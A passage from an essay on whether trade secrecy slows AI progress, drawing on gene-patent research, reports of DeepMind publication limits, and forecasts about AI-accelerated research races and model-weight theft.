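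Genetics provides a second example. NBER's *How Intellectual Property Rights Affect Innovation* (2011) summarises Heidi Williams's study of genes that Celera sequenced before the public Human Genome Project. Celera charged some institutions for its data and restricted how researchers could use it. From 2001 to 2009, scientists published 35% fewer papers on those genes than on others, and the gap lasted more than five years after all the genes entered the public domain. Williams didn't measure the overall effect of Celera's work, which may have pushed the public project to move faster.

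These studies may overstate how much secrecy slows AI progress, because a patent or exclusive rights to a gene can block a whole line of research, while an AI developer's rivals are free to discover its secret method themselves or find another. They could also understate the effect, since AI researchers build on each other's work much more quickly than researchers in those fields. Companies are already sharing less. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) describes a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The report drew on accounts from seven current and former DeepMind scientists.

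### Short-lived secrets in a close race

Protecting a secret for even a few months can be worthwhile if its holder gains a more lasting advantage in that time. Like Amodei, Dean expects a small lead to grow once AI systems can substantially speed up AI research. In that situation, a method that stays exclusive only long enough to train one model could matter more than one that saves money for years.

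Faster research also makes each month of secrecy more valuable. If methods improve threefold a year, a two-month lead gives about a 1.2× advantage. If AI speeds up one company's research tenfold, two months would bring as much progress as 20 months do now, and the same lead would give about a 6× advantage. But a rival with similar AI systems would also rediscover secrets much faster, so a secret that now lasts ten months might last only one. A short lead becomes decisive only if the rival can't speed up its research as much.

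Even a lead that doesn't grow can affect safety. *Situational Awareness* argues that a country one or two years ahead would have time to deal with dangerous problems before building more powerful systems, while a country one or two months ahead would feel forced to rush. This gives governments a reason to care about secrets that have little commercial value left. The argument depends on the leader using the extra time for safety, which secrecy doesn't guarantee.

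Secrets could last longer in such a race than they do now. Buck and Anders point out that competition now pushes companies to release new models quickly, which soon shows outsiders what is possible. A company whose own AI had put it far ahead would be under less pressure to release its best model and could keep it for internal research, and rumours might stop too. Its secrets could then stay hidden just when outside researchers and governments most needed to understand what it was doing.

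Once AI systems can do research, protecting methods wouldn't be enough to preserve a lead, because a rival could steal a system's weights. Aschenbrenner calls this perhaps the most worrying scenario of all, and in Dean's forecast China steals the weights of the leading American model in early 2027. Old weights may lose their commercial value within months, but a thief would need only a few months with a system that can do research to start catching up.
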